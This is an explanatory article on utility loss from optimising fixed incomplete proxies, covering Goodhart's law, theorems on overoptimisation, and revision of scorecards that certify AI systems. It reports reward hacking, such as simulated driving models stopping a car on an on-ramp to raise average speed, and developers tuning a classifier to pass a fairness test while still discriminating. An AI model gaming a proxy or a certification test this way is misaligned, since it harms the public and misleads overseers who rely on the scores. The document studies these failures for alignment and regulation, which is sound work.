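# Utility loss from optimising fixed incomplete proxies, and the revision of scorecards that certify AI systems

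## What are an incomplete proxy and a certification scorecard?

A proxy is a simple quantity that people measure and try to raise in place of something complicated that they want. Test scores are a proxy for education, for example, and gross domestic product for welfare. A proxy is incomplete when it leaves out some of what its author cares about. Regulators who certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems with a fixed list of tests rely on an incomplete proxy, because the list rarely covers everything that makes a system acceptable to the public. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers have long described how such measures go wrong when people try to raise them, and computer scientists have more recently begun to prove theorems about this.

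### A department that counts papers

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy article by Neth, describes a university department that wants successful research and counts publications. At first the research improves along with the count. But staff time is limited, and eventually the easiest way to add a paper is to spend less time making papers significant or original. The department ends up flooding journals with variations on one article, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

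Most of the terms for such cases come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The *principal* is the person or group whose goals count, which is the department here but could be a designer, a regulator or the public. The *true objective* is everything the principal cares about, written as a utility function, which gives each state of the world a number, higher for better. An *attribute* is a feature of the world that the true objective depends on, whether or not anyone can measure it. The number of papers and their originality are both attributes. An *incomplete proxy* is a metric that depends on only some of the attributes, and the missing ones are *unlisted attributes* (called "unmentioned" in the technical papers). *Optimisation* is any process that keeps changing the world so that the proxy goes up. Optimisation has two limits. Each attribute has a *floor*,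 the lowest value it can take, and a *feasibility constraint* caps total resources, so that past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

Neth gives a numerical example with two attributes, happiness and beauty. The same arithmetic applies to the department if x is the quantity of papers and y is their significance, each on an arbitrary scale. True utility is x + y. Both attributes have a floor of 0, and the feasible combinations are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64.

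Suppose the department starts with x and y both at 3, a utility of 6, and sets out to maximise x alone. If it uses up its spare resources first, x rises to about 3.58 and utility to 6.58, while y stays at 3. After that, the department can raise x only by reducing y. A small increase in x at first lowers y by one and a half times as much, and this ratio grows as the department continues. The process ends with y at its minimum and both x and utility at about 4.25. *Overoptimisation* is the stretch after the peak in utility, where the proxy keeps rising and the true objective falls.

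The damage can be measured in two natural ways. The *ideal loss* is the best achievable true utility minus the utility that the department reaches by maximising the proxy, here about 2.4. The *actual loss* is the starting utility minus the utility reached, here 6 minus 4.25, or 1.75. The actual loss can be negative even when the ideal loss is positive. If the department had started with x and y both at 2, for a utility of 4, maximising x would have left it slightly better off, with an actual loss of about −0.25, but the ideal loss would still have been 2.4.

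### Omission, wrong weights and mere correlation

Neth distinguishes *omission* from two other ways a proxy can fall short of the true objective. A proxy with *wrong weights* includes the right attributes but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, the department might weight papers and significance equally when significance matters far more. A *correlated* proxy may include nothing the principal values. The department might count grant applications, which nobody there values for their own sake, because busy researchers tend to file more of them.

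Real proxies often mix these faults. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty reward functions (the scores that learning systems train to increase) for simulated tasks. One gives too little weight to acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions. Another replaces commute time with average vehicle speed. In a third kind of error, which they call a fault of scope, a city monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This is really an omission, since local streets matter to the city but the metric leaves them out. A proxy in their pandemic simulation is also an omission, although Pan and colleagues classify it with the speed example. It covers health and the economy but leaves out the political cost of restrictions.

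Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) have since defined correlation formally in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy*, meaning an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Average speed qualifies because in normal traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the correlation need not hold in situations that normal driving never produces, and optimising the proxy may lead to exactly those situations. In the simulation by Pan and colleagues, larger models learned to stop a car permanently on the on-ramp. The more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down to let it in, so average speed rose, but average commute time got worse because the stopped car's passengers never arrived. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward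 hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy did. That threshold resembles a positive actual loss, with ordinary behaviour as the starting point.

An incomplete proxy will often also be correlated with the true objective at first, so the categories overlap. Omission is the main concern in what follows. A regulator can fix a wrong weight by changing a number, but fixing an omission requires someone to notice the missing attribute and find a way to measure it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty reward function with an incomplete contract, an old problem in law and economics. An ideal contract would specify what each party owes in every situation. Actual contracts don't, partly because some facts can't be observed and others can be observed but not verified by a court. A list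 of tests has the same gap wherever the certifier cannot check what matters.

### Goodhart's law

The general warning about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities.

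Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the law into four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** a high score is partly noise, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship, as when a planner picks a windy site and builds so many windmills that the wind drops.
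- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, exploits the metric.

In their scheme, omission is an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. They count it as regressional if the missing factor behaves like the noise the regulator had already assumed, and as extremal if it does not. In the department, optimisation steadily reduces the missing factor, so it does not behave like noise and the extremal label fits better. If the optimiser is a separate party with its own interests, the adversarial label applies as well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", named after the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The regulator offers an incentive, and the agent raises the metric by changing a factor that the regulator had treated as constant.

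How much harm omission can do depends on the floors, the constraint and how much the unlisted attributes matter. In Neth's example, the floor stopped the decline at 4.25. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) claims that optimisation will do arbitrarily large damage to the omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy, but this does not describe every case.

### Scorecards and pass marks

Manheim and Garrabrant's model contains the simplest form of a certificate, in which a regulator picks a threshold on a metric and permits only the states that reach it. A *pass mark* is such a threshold, set as the minimum result the regulator accepts on one test. A *scorecard* is a list of tests, each with its own pass mark, and *certification* is the regulator's decision that a system has met every pass mark. The *revision interval* is the time between one change to the scorecard and the next.

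Suppose a health regulator certifies chatbots that answer patients' questions. To be certified, a chatbot must answer at least 90% of a bank of medical questions correctly, refer at least 99% of described emergencies to an ambulance service, and be no more than two percentage points less accurate in Spanish than in English. It must meet every requirement, so a chatbot that refers only 98% of emergencies fails, however well it does on the rest. If the regulator rewrites the list of requirements every January, the revision interval is one year. The list omits whether patients put off seeing a doctor because the chatbot has reassured them. This unlisted attribute may matter more to their health than the last few points of accuracy.

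Certification is close to auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of the company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit can end in a long report full of reservations, whereas a certificate reduces the findings to yes or no, which makes it easier to use and gives the developer a definite threshold to aim for. The paper also restates Goodhart's law for this setting: when a metric becomes a compliance target, companies optimise for it and lose sight of the outcome it was meant to track.

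Separate pass marks stop a developer from letting one listed attribute fall below its mark to gain on another, but they do not protect attributes that aren't listed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, names metric gaming as a central weakness of existing safety regimes. One of its examples is a classifier whose makers tune it to pass a test of demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) while it still discriminates through stand-in variables. As part of its remedy, the proposal replaces a single score with a separate gate, or pass mark, for each dimension, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor human control.

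### Principal and agent, regulator and developer

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a human (the principal) supplies the proxy, and an AI system (the agent) optimises it on the human's behalf. In their example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

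In certification, the developer is the agent rather than the AI system, and it shapes the system to pass. The principal's role is split between a regulator, who writes the scorecard, and the public, whose interests the scorecard is meant to serve.

| | Research department | Certified medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | Successful research | Everything the public wants from the chatbot |
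| Proxy | Number of papers | The scorecard |
| Author of the proxy | Head of department | Regulator |
| Optimiser | Staff | Developer |
| An unlisted attribute | Originality | Patients who delay seeing a doctor |
| Who bears the omission | The department and its readers | The public |

The correspondence is imperfect. The robot in the model has no aim beyond the proxy, whereas a developer wants sales and may see the scorecard as a hurdle to them. A developer also knows things about its system that the regulator does not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) addresses this gap and characterises the rules that can, in principle, keep out non-compliant providers without excluding compliant ones. Even a rule that sorts providers perfectly can give a weak standard false legitimacy if the regulator's chosen surrogates do not track its actual concern. So an omission in a scorecard can do harm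 that an omission in a department's paper count does not, because the certificate leads the public to believe that someone has checked.

### The improvement guarantee

An *improvement guarantee* ("the guarantee" for short) is a proof that optimisation leaves the principal better off than at the start. A principal can have the guarantee and still end up far below the best achievable state, because it only compares the result with the starting point. For a scorecard, the natural starting point is the state of the world on the day the scorecard takes effect.

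Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their conditions, a principal who sets one incomplete proxy and never changes it eventually ends up worse off, but one who changes the proxy at regular intervals can be guaranteed to avoid that loss, at least in theory and under further conditions. Anyone who writes a scorecard therefore has to ask when a fixed proxy leaves the principal worse off, how large the loss can be, and whether revision prevents it. The theorems answer these questions for an agent that raises a continuous score as high as possible. A developer facing a pass mark, however, can stop once it has passed, and can read the next edition of the scorecard before deciding what to do.

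## When does optimising a fixed incomplete proxy make things worse?

The department that counts papers ends up worse off because of where it started, how quickly its resources ran out and how low the significance of its papers could fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for conditions that produce such a loss whichever attributes the principal lists and however the agent goes about its task. They first prove what optimisation does to the unlisted attributes, then work out when that outcome is bad for the principal.

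### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute in the true objective. The department has two attributes, so L is 2. The utility function U is continuous, so a tiny change in an attribute changes utility only slightly. It is also strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Something the principal wants less of, such as pollution, therefore has to be listed as its opposite, clean air.

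The feasibility constraint is a function C, which one can read as the resources a state uses minus the resources available. For the department, C is 2ˣ + 2ʸ − 20. C is continuous and strictly increasing too, so raising any attribute always uses more resources and lowering it always frees some. A state is feasible if C is zero or less and every attribute is at or above its floor.

The principal picks J of the L attributes, where J < L, and gives the agent a proxy that depends only on those J. The proxy must be continuous and strictly increasing in each chosen attribute, but the principal is otherwise free to design it. It may even weigh the chosen attributes exactly as the true objective does, in which case any harm comes only from omitting the others.

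The agent starts from a given state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. In the long run it pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value, or beyond any limit if no highest value exists. The model does not specify the route. The agent may use up spare resources before cutting the unlisted attributes, or cut them at once, and the proxy may even dip along the way. So a result that holds for every route holds for every optimisation algorithm that eventually optimises the proxy in this way. As Neth points out, the theorems concern the long run. Predicting how soon the damage arrives requires further assumptions about the route.

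### Unlisted attributes end at their floors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the idea behind the first theorem informally before the model existed. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Theorem 1 shows that, within the model, this always happens if the process converges, meaning that the world settles towards a single final state. In that state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

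The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world has settled with some unlisted attribute still above its floor. The agent could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. Because C is strictly increasing, this would free some resources, which the agent could use to increase a listed attribute, raising the proxy. So the settled state did not have the highest feasible proxy value, which contradicts the assumption that the agent maximises the proxy.

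Suppose the department's staff have settled at x = 4 papers and y = 2 significance, which uses 16 + 4 = 20 units, the whole budget. If they let significance drop to 1, it uses 2 units instead of 4, which leaves 18 for papers, and x can rise to about 4.17. The same argument applies at y = 1 and at every later stage until y can fall no further.

These assumptions matter because the agent has a reason to lower an attribute only if doing so frees resources that it can use to increase the proxy. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that these assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a hasty reader might think the result deeper than it is. The criticism is fair, but the assumptions also make the theorem easy to apply, since one can check whether two attributes compete for resources. In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in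 Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) traces the phenomenon to "incompleteness and shared resources". Omitting an attribute that draws on a separate budget would not cause this kind of harm.

The proof does not use the true objective. Neth observes that the theorem therefore also covers some correlated proxies, such as the number of grant applications. If writing applications takes time from research, optimising their number reduces research to its minimum.

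Theorem 1 also does not establish that the principal ends up worse off, since an attribute at its floor may be what the principal would choose. Neth gives an example with utility x + 2y, the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy y. Moving a unit from x to y always removes 1 from utility and adds 2. By maximising y, the agent drives x to its floor and reaches the best feasible state. Whether the principal loses depends on how much utility is lost and gained when the agent trades one attribute for another, and on how far the agent can continue that trade.

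### The department with lower floors

In the department the terms get steadily worse. Utility fell from 6 to about 4.25 when the start was (3, 3) and the floor of y was 0. A floor of 0 is natural if the worst a paper can do is waste its readers' time, but one might want to let significance go negative, because some papers mislead their readers and the field would be better off without them. The table gives the outcome for several floors, with everything else unchanged.

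| Floor of y | Final x | Final utility | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 11.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 101.68 |

With a floor of 3, the department can use only its spare resources, and optimising the proxy leaves it somewhat better off. With a floor of 2, it ends up exactly as well off as it began, and with any lower floor it ends up worse off.

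Lowering y barely raises the proxy, because 2ˣ has to stay below 20 and x therefore can't exceed about 4.32. When the floor drops from −10 to −100, the department loses another 90 units of significance, and x rises by less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. A sensible head of department would refuse that trade, but the agent makes it because the proxy still goes up.

### Theorem 2 and the order of its quantifiers

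Theorem 2 generalises this table using the term *u-costly*. For a given number u, optimisation is u-costly if it eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, whichever route the agent takes. More exactly, if the proxy approaches its highest value and stays close to it, utility must end up no higher than u. If the proxy only returns repeatedly to near its highest value, utility must keep returning to u or below.

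The theorem links two statements. One concerns the shape of the problem:

- For every utility level u, the set of affordable states with utility of at least u is compact.

The other concerns what optimisation does:

- For every utility level u, every proxy on fewer than L attributes and every unlisted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor of k is below B, optimisation is u-costly.

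Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each statement implies the other.

The order matters because B is chosen after u. To show that utility falls to −1,000, one has to find the value of B for −1,000 and check that the floor is below it. In the department, B is 2 for a utility of 6, about −0.26 for a utility of 4 and about −4.32 for a utility of 0. So the theorem implies that no level of utility is safe if the floors might be low enough, but not that a principal faces unlimited losses when the floors are fixed. In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimising a fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal "arbitrarily worse off", which is true only if the floors are low enough.

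Setting u equal to the starting utility gives a condition under which the improvement guarantee fails. If the problem has the right shape and the floor of at least one unlisted attribute is below the matching B, the principal ends up worse off than at the start, whatever the proxy or route. The margin can be narrow. The department that started at (2, 2) gained slightly with a floor of 0, but would have lost with a floor of −0.3.

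### What compactness means

In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. A disk is compact only if it includes its rim, and an endless strip is never compact. In this model, the set includes its edges because U and C are continuous, so it is compact exactly when it is bounded.

Compactness requires a bounded set of states that are both feasible with the available resources and good enough for the principal, meaning that they give a utility of at least u. If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or not good enough. Neither condition is sufficient by itself to bound the set. The definition ignores the floors, so feasible states can always get worse without running out of resources, and good-enough states can always include more of everything.

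For the department and a utility of 6, the overlap is a thin lens between the line x + y = 6 and the curve where the budget runs out, which meet at (2, 4) and (4, 2). The lens is longer for a lower utility, but it always has two ends.

With utility x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5, the overlap is unbounded on one side, so it is not compact. Starting from (0, 2), the world can move to (−2, 3), (−4, 4) and so on indefinitely while utility stays at 4 and resources are left over. The proxy y is harmless here, but a failure of compactness doesn't make every proxy safe. If the principal lists x instead of y, the agent drives y to its floor and final utility is 5 plus the value of that floor, or −95 for a floor of −100. Theorem 2 covers all incomplete proxies, so a single harmless one is enough to break the equivalence.

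Compactness also requires that utility have no lower limit, which Neth considers implausible.

### Why compactness leads to harm

The department example again illustrates the proof. Among the affordable states with a utility of at least 6, the one with the highest x is (4, 2), at the tip of the lens. If the floor of y is below 2, the department can cut y a little further and push x above 4. An agent that maximises x will therefore eventually go above 4 and stay there. No affordable state with x above 4 has a utility of 6 or more, so utility must have dropped below 6, whatever route the agent took.

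The general proof has the same steps. Fix a utility level u, a proxy and an unlisted attribute k, and consider the feasible states with utility of at least u. If there are none, utility is already below u. Otherwise this set is compact, so k has a lowest value in it, which can serve as B. Suppose the floor of k is below B. The proxy is continuous, so it reaches a maximum on the set, at a state where k is still above its floor. The agent can therefore lower k slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and obtain a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u can offer. An agent that pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value must therefore end up in a state where utility is below u.

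B is therefore the lowest value attribute k can take while utility can still reach u, even if everyone spends the freed resources as well as possible on the other attributes. Below B, no gain in the listed attributes can make up for the loss. Neth restates the theorem so that this need hold only for at least one unlisted attribute, but the argument works for any of them. On this model, optimising a scorecard that covers ninety-nine of a hundred attributes can still lower utility through the one it omits.

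For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that compactness fails at some utility level u. Then some attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state of the world stays feasible and utility stays at or above u. They choose a proxy that includes only that attribute if it can rise without limit, or every other attribute if it can fall without limit. In both cases they construct a path along which the agent maximises the proxy and utility repeatedly returns to at least u.

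### Diminishing returns and rising costs

Nobody can check compactness directly for a research department, let alone for a society. Proposition 1 in the same paper gives conditions that are easier to recognise. They use the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is the gain in true utility from a small increase in that attribute, per unit of the resource the increase uses. For attribute i, this is (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), evaluated at the current state.

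Compactness holds if three things are true:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero.
2. U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms with one attribute per term.
3. The marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

Sensitivity can shrink because the principal cares less about each extra unit, as when a city already has plenty of parks, or because each extra unit costs more than the last, since people make the cheapest improvements first. In the department, only the cost changes. Every unit of x adds 1 to utility, but its cost doubles with each step, so the sensitivity of x halves, from about 0.18 at x = 3 to about 0.09 at x = 4. At (4, 2), the sensitivity of y is about 0.36, four times that of x, so moving a little of the budget from significance to quantity loses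 four times as much utility as it gains.

The proposition follows from how sensitivities change as the agent moves resources from unlisted to listed attributes. The sensitivity of the listed attributes falls towards zero, while that of the unlisted ones stays the same or rises because they are shrinking. After some point, moving another unit of resources loses more utility than it gains, by at least a fixed margin. The minimum marginal cost means that large changes in the attributes require moving large amounts of resources, so the losses add up without limit.

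These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the department's case, the third condition fails because the marginal cost of y is proportional to 2ʸ, which approaches zero as y falls. The set of states with utility of at least u is still compact, because x can never exceed 4.32 and y must therefore be at least u − 4.32.

Diminishing returns and rising costs are common enough that economists routinely assume them. Separability is harder to accept. It means that the value of one attribute never depends on the level of another, but originality presumably matters more in a paper that is also correct. The reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell who objected to the assumptions of strict increase called separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted it written out in the formulas. A problem without separability may still be compact, but Proposition 1 cannot establish that it is.

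The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, combined the two results into one list of conditions. Using the AI system will be worse than leaving it off if the floors are low enough, if each attribute adds to utility and uses resources independently of the others, if a unit of any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and if returns diminish towards zero. A principal can often judge from experience whether returns diminish, but the floors are much harder to judge because they are how bad each attribute could get under optimisation pressure that nobody has yet applied.

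### The recommender system

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender example, true utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, representing limits on users' attention and interface space. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being.

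The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of the two listed attributes, it is highest when each of them is √50, or about 7.07, and diversity and well-being are 0. True utility is then about 14.14, so the ideal loss is about 5.86.

The actual loss depends on the starting state. Suppose revenue and engagement quality begin at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total utility of 18. The squares add up to 90, so the system has some resources to spare. Suppose too that it raises the two listed attributes equally, first using the spare resources and then drawing equally on diversity and well-being. Utility rises to about 19.5 as the spare resources run out, reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.14. The system continues past the maximum because the proxy keeps rising. One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell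 propose is for the principal to step in before the decline.

In their simulation, utility likewise rises at first, levels off and then falls. They report an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designer might list. This is because the example is symmetric, so any two attributes lead to the same final total of 14.14, which is worse than the starting state. Listing one attribute would give a total of 10, and listing three would give about 17.3, so in this case a longer list reliably reduces the damage.

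Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute these losses to Theorem 2, but the example does not satisfy the assumptions of their model. The feasible states form a ball of radius 10 in four dimensions, and no state in the ball has a utility below −20. The constraint is also not increasing below zero. Because −3 and 3 have the same square, moving diversity from 0 to −3 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent has no reason to do it. Diversity and well-being therefore stop at 0, and the final total is 14.14, however far below zero their floors are. The example does show overoptimisation, but the loss is limited.

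The loss can grow without limit if the constraint uses powers of two instead of squares, as in the department example, so that 2 raised to each of the four attributes adds up to at most 128. The best state again has all four attributes at 5 and a total of 20. With the floors at 0, maximising revenue plus engagement quality now ends at a total of about 11.95. With the floors of diversity and well-being at −10, it ends at about −8, and with those floors at −100, at about −188. Two constraints can therefore have the same best state but completely different worst outcomes, depending on whether the agent can always gain a little more by lowering an attribute that is already very low.

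### A small weight compared with no weight

Optimising a proxy can lead to a very bad state even if the proxy lists every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls, and this set can include very bad states. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, some complete proxy takes true utility down to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI manager cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

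Suppose the department's proxy is x plus a fraction of y, while the true objective still weights them equally. If the fraction is a quarter, the department ends at (4, 2) with a utility of 6, the same utility as at the start. If the fraction is one nineteenth, the department ends at y = 0 with a utility of 4.25, the same result as omitting y from the proxy when the floor is 0.

But the two proxies lead to different results once the floor is lower. With a floor of −100, the department still stops at y = 0 under the proxy that gives y a weight of one nineteenth, because beyond that point each extra unit of x requires giving up more than nineteen units of y, which no longer raises the proxy. With y omitted, the department lowers y to −95.68. In a problem like this one, where each extra unit of x requires giving up more y than the last, including an attribute puts some limit on the loss even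 if its weight is far too low, and that limit does not depend on the floor.

Under the conditions of Theorem 2, every proxy that omits an attribute does harm once the floor is low enough. Cross and colleagues' theorem shows only that some harmful complete proxy exists, and they stress that they have not estimated how likely a training process is to produce one. A principal who lists every attribute but guesses the weights may therefore do well or badly, whereas if the principal omits an attribute that competes for resources, only the floor limits the decline.

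## Do the theorem's assumptions hold, and what bounds the loss?

If only the floors limit the decline, the loss depends heavily on where real floors lie. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim in their introduction that the principal eventually loses "starting from any initial state", but their Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough. With fixed floors the claim can't be right, because true utility is lowest when every attribute is at its floor, and a principal who starts there cannot lose, whatever the proxy. In the department with floors of 0, the principal gains from any start with a utility below about 4.25.

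Fixed floors also cap the loss. When the agent finishes maximising the proxy, it has no resources left, because it would have spent any remainder on a listed attribute. The final state is therefore on the Pareto frontier, as with the complete proxies that Cross and colleagues study, so neither fault can reduce utility below the frontier's minimum. In the department, that minimum is 4.25, so the ideal loss never exceeds about 2.4. In the content recommender with floors of 0, the minimum is 10 and the best total is 20.

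### Neth's two objections to compactness

Neth calls the eventual fall in true utility "proxy failure". The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which describes a pressure that drives proxies away from goals in settings as different as government and evolution. Neth asks when this pressure does harm, and argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong.

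Compactness is too weak a condition because a problem can satisfy it without harm resulting. The department satisfies it, yet starting from (2, 2) it ends up slightly better off, because the floor of 0 stops the decline before it causes a net loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a sufficiently low floor as a separate requirement, so this objection applies more to their summary of the theorem than to the theorem itself.

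The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below 0, every state that satisfies the resource constraint has a utility of at least 0. Because the definition ignores the floors, these states extend downwards without limit, so the set of them is unbounded and not compact. Neth objects that a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Unbounded utility functions also cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

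His example applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the department's utility. The function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order. True utility becomes σ(x + y), which is about 0.9987 at the best feasible state, 0.9975 at (3, 3) and 0.9859 where the agent stops. The agent takes the same route to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

The objection is correct, but Theorem 2 needs only a small repair. The proof that compactness leads to harm works with one utility level at a time, so showing that the improvement guarantee fails requires compactness only at the starting level. For the starting state (3, 3), the feasible states that are at least as good form the same thin lens as before, with tips at (4, 2) and (2, 4). The lens is compact, so any floor of y below 2 still leaves the department worse off than at the start. With σ(x +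 y), compactness fails only for levels of 0 or less, which utility can't reach.

A lower limit does change the size of the loss. Suppose the sigmoid applies to each attribute separately, so that utility is σ(x) + σ(y), which limits the damage from low significance. From (3, 3), utility falls from about 1.91 to about 1.49 if the floor of y is 0, and to about 0.99 if the floor is −100. Lowering the floor further makes almost no difference. The department still loses utility, but never more than about 0.92.

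### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility has at least one unlisted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, an agent that settles at the proxy's maximum has driven all the unlisted attributes to their floors. Under Minimal Balance, this final state falls short of the highest possible true utility, so the ideal loss is positive.

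The department satisfies Minimal Balance when the floor of significance (y) is 0, because significance in the best state is about 3.32, which is above the floor. If the floor were 3.5, the best feasible state would have significance at 3.5 and papers (x) at about 3.12. Maximising papers would lead to that same state, so the ideal loss would be zero.

Minimal Balance and compactness are logically independent. The sigmoid example satisfies Minimal Balance without compactness. Neth gives an example of compactness without Minimal Balance, with utility x + 2y, the constraint 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, floors of 0 and x unlisted. Raising x uses up so much of the limit of 20 that x is already 0 in the best feasible state, so an agent that maximises y does no harm.

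Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a reasonable settlement would leave something for at least one party that the proxy doesn't represent. The analogy is suggestive, but bargaining parties have claims of their own, whereas an attribute deserves resources only if it contributes enough to true utility. With utility x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5, the best use of the budget keeps x at its minimum. So defending Minimal Balance requires some reason, such as diminishing returns in the listed attributes, to think that the first resources given to an unlisted attribute would add more utility than they would elsewhere.

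*Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the starting state instead of the best one. It holds if some unlisted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, the agent finishes in a state with that attribute at its floor if it settles, so the actual loss is positive. The department satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, but it doesn't if it starts at (2, 2). Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, since the best state is at least as good as the start and therefore can't have the unlisted attribute at its floor.

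Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance comes close to being the conclusion it is meant to prove. It is useful because a principal can examine it without knowing the agent's route or the exact proxy. For the medical chatbot, the principal would suppose that reassured patients put off seeing a doctor for as long as possible, and ask whether any achievable gain in accuracy or emergency referrals would make up for the delay. If none would, and patients delay less than that today, Actual Balance holds. A developer that maximised the listed results would then leave the public worse off, if preventing delay competes with those results for resources.

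The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with *all* the unlisted attributes at their floors is worse than the start. Suppose all four attributes of the content recommender start at 4, for a total of 16. Actual Balance fails because a state with either diversity or well-being at 0 and the other three attributes at about 5.77 has a total of 17.3, more than the start. But maximising revenue plus engagement quality drives both diversity and well-being to 0 and ends at 14.14, an actual loss of 1.86.

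### How much each condition assumes about utility

Someone may doubt that research success or public welfare has a true numerical value, so Neth asks how far the numbers can change before each condition fails.

| | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it helps to prove | Utility falls to any chosen level if a floor is low enough | The ideal loss is positive | The actual loss is positive |
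| Changes to utility that preserve it | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Any change that keeps the same best states | Any change that keeps the ranking of states |
| What the numbers must mean | How large one difference is compared with another | Which states are best | Which of two states is better |
| Department from (3, 3), with σ(x + y) | Fails | Holds | Holds |

Decision theorists usually allow utility to be rescaled by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The sigmoid keeps the ranking but changes the relative size of the differences. Compactness can therefore hold on one scale and fail on another, even if both rank all states identically. Actual Balance can't change in this way, because it only compares the starting state with states where one particular attribute is at its floor. It therefore doesn't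 need a complete ranking.

The one-level repair of Theorem 2 also depends only on the ranking, because it uses the set of states within the resource limit that are at least as good as the start. If that set is compact and an unlisted attribute's floor is below the corresponding value B, every feasible state with the attribute at its floor is worse than the start, which is Neth's condition of Actual Balance. For the department starting at (3, 3), B is 2, and Actual Balance holds exactly when the floor of y is below 2. Actual Balance therefore largely restates the theorem's requirement that the floor be low enough, with the floors fixed at their real values.

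### Starting from a poor state

Neth defends Actual Balance with Chesterton's fence, the principle that a reformer should not remove a fence before learning why someone put it there. On this view, the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and there is some reason for the way things are. This is plausible for an institution that people have corrected over many years, such as a research department with a good reputation, but much less plausible where things are already bad.

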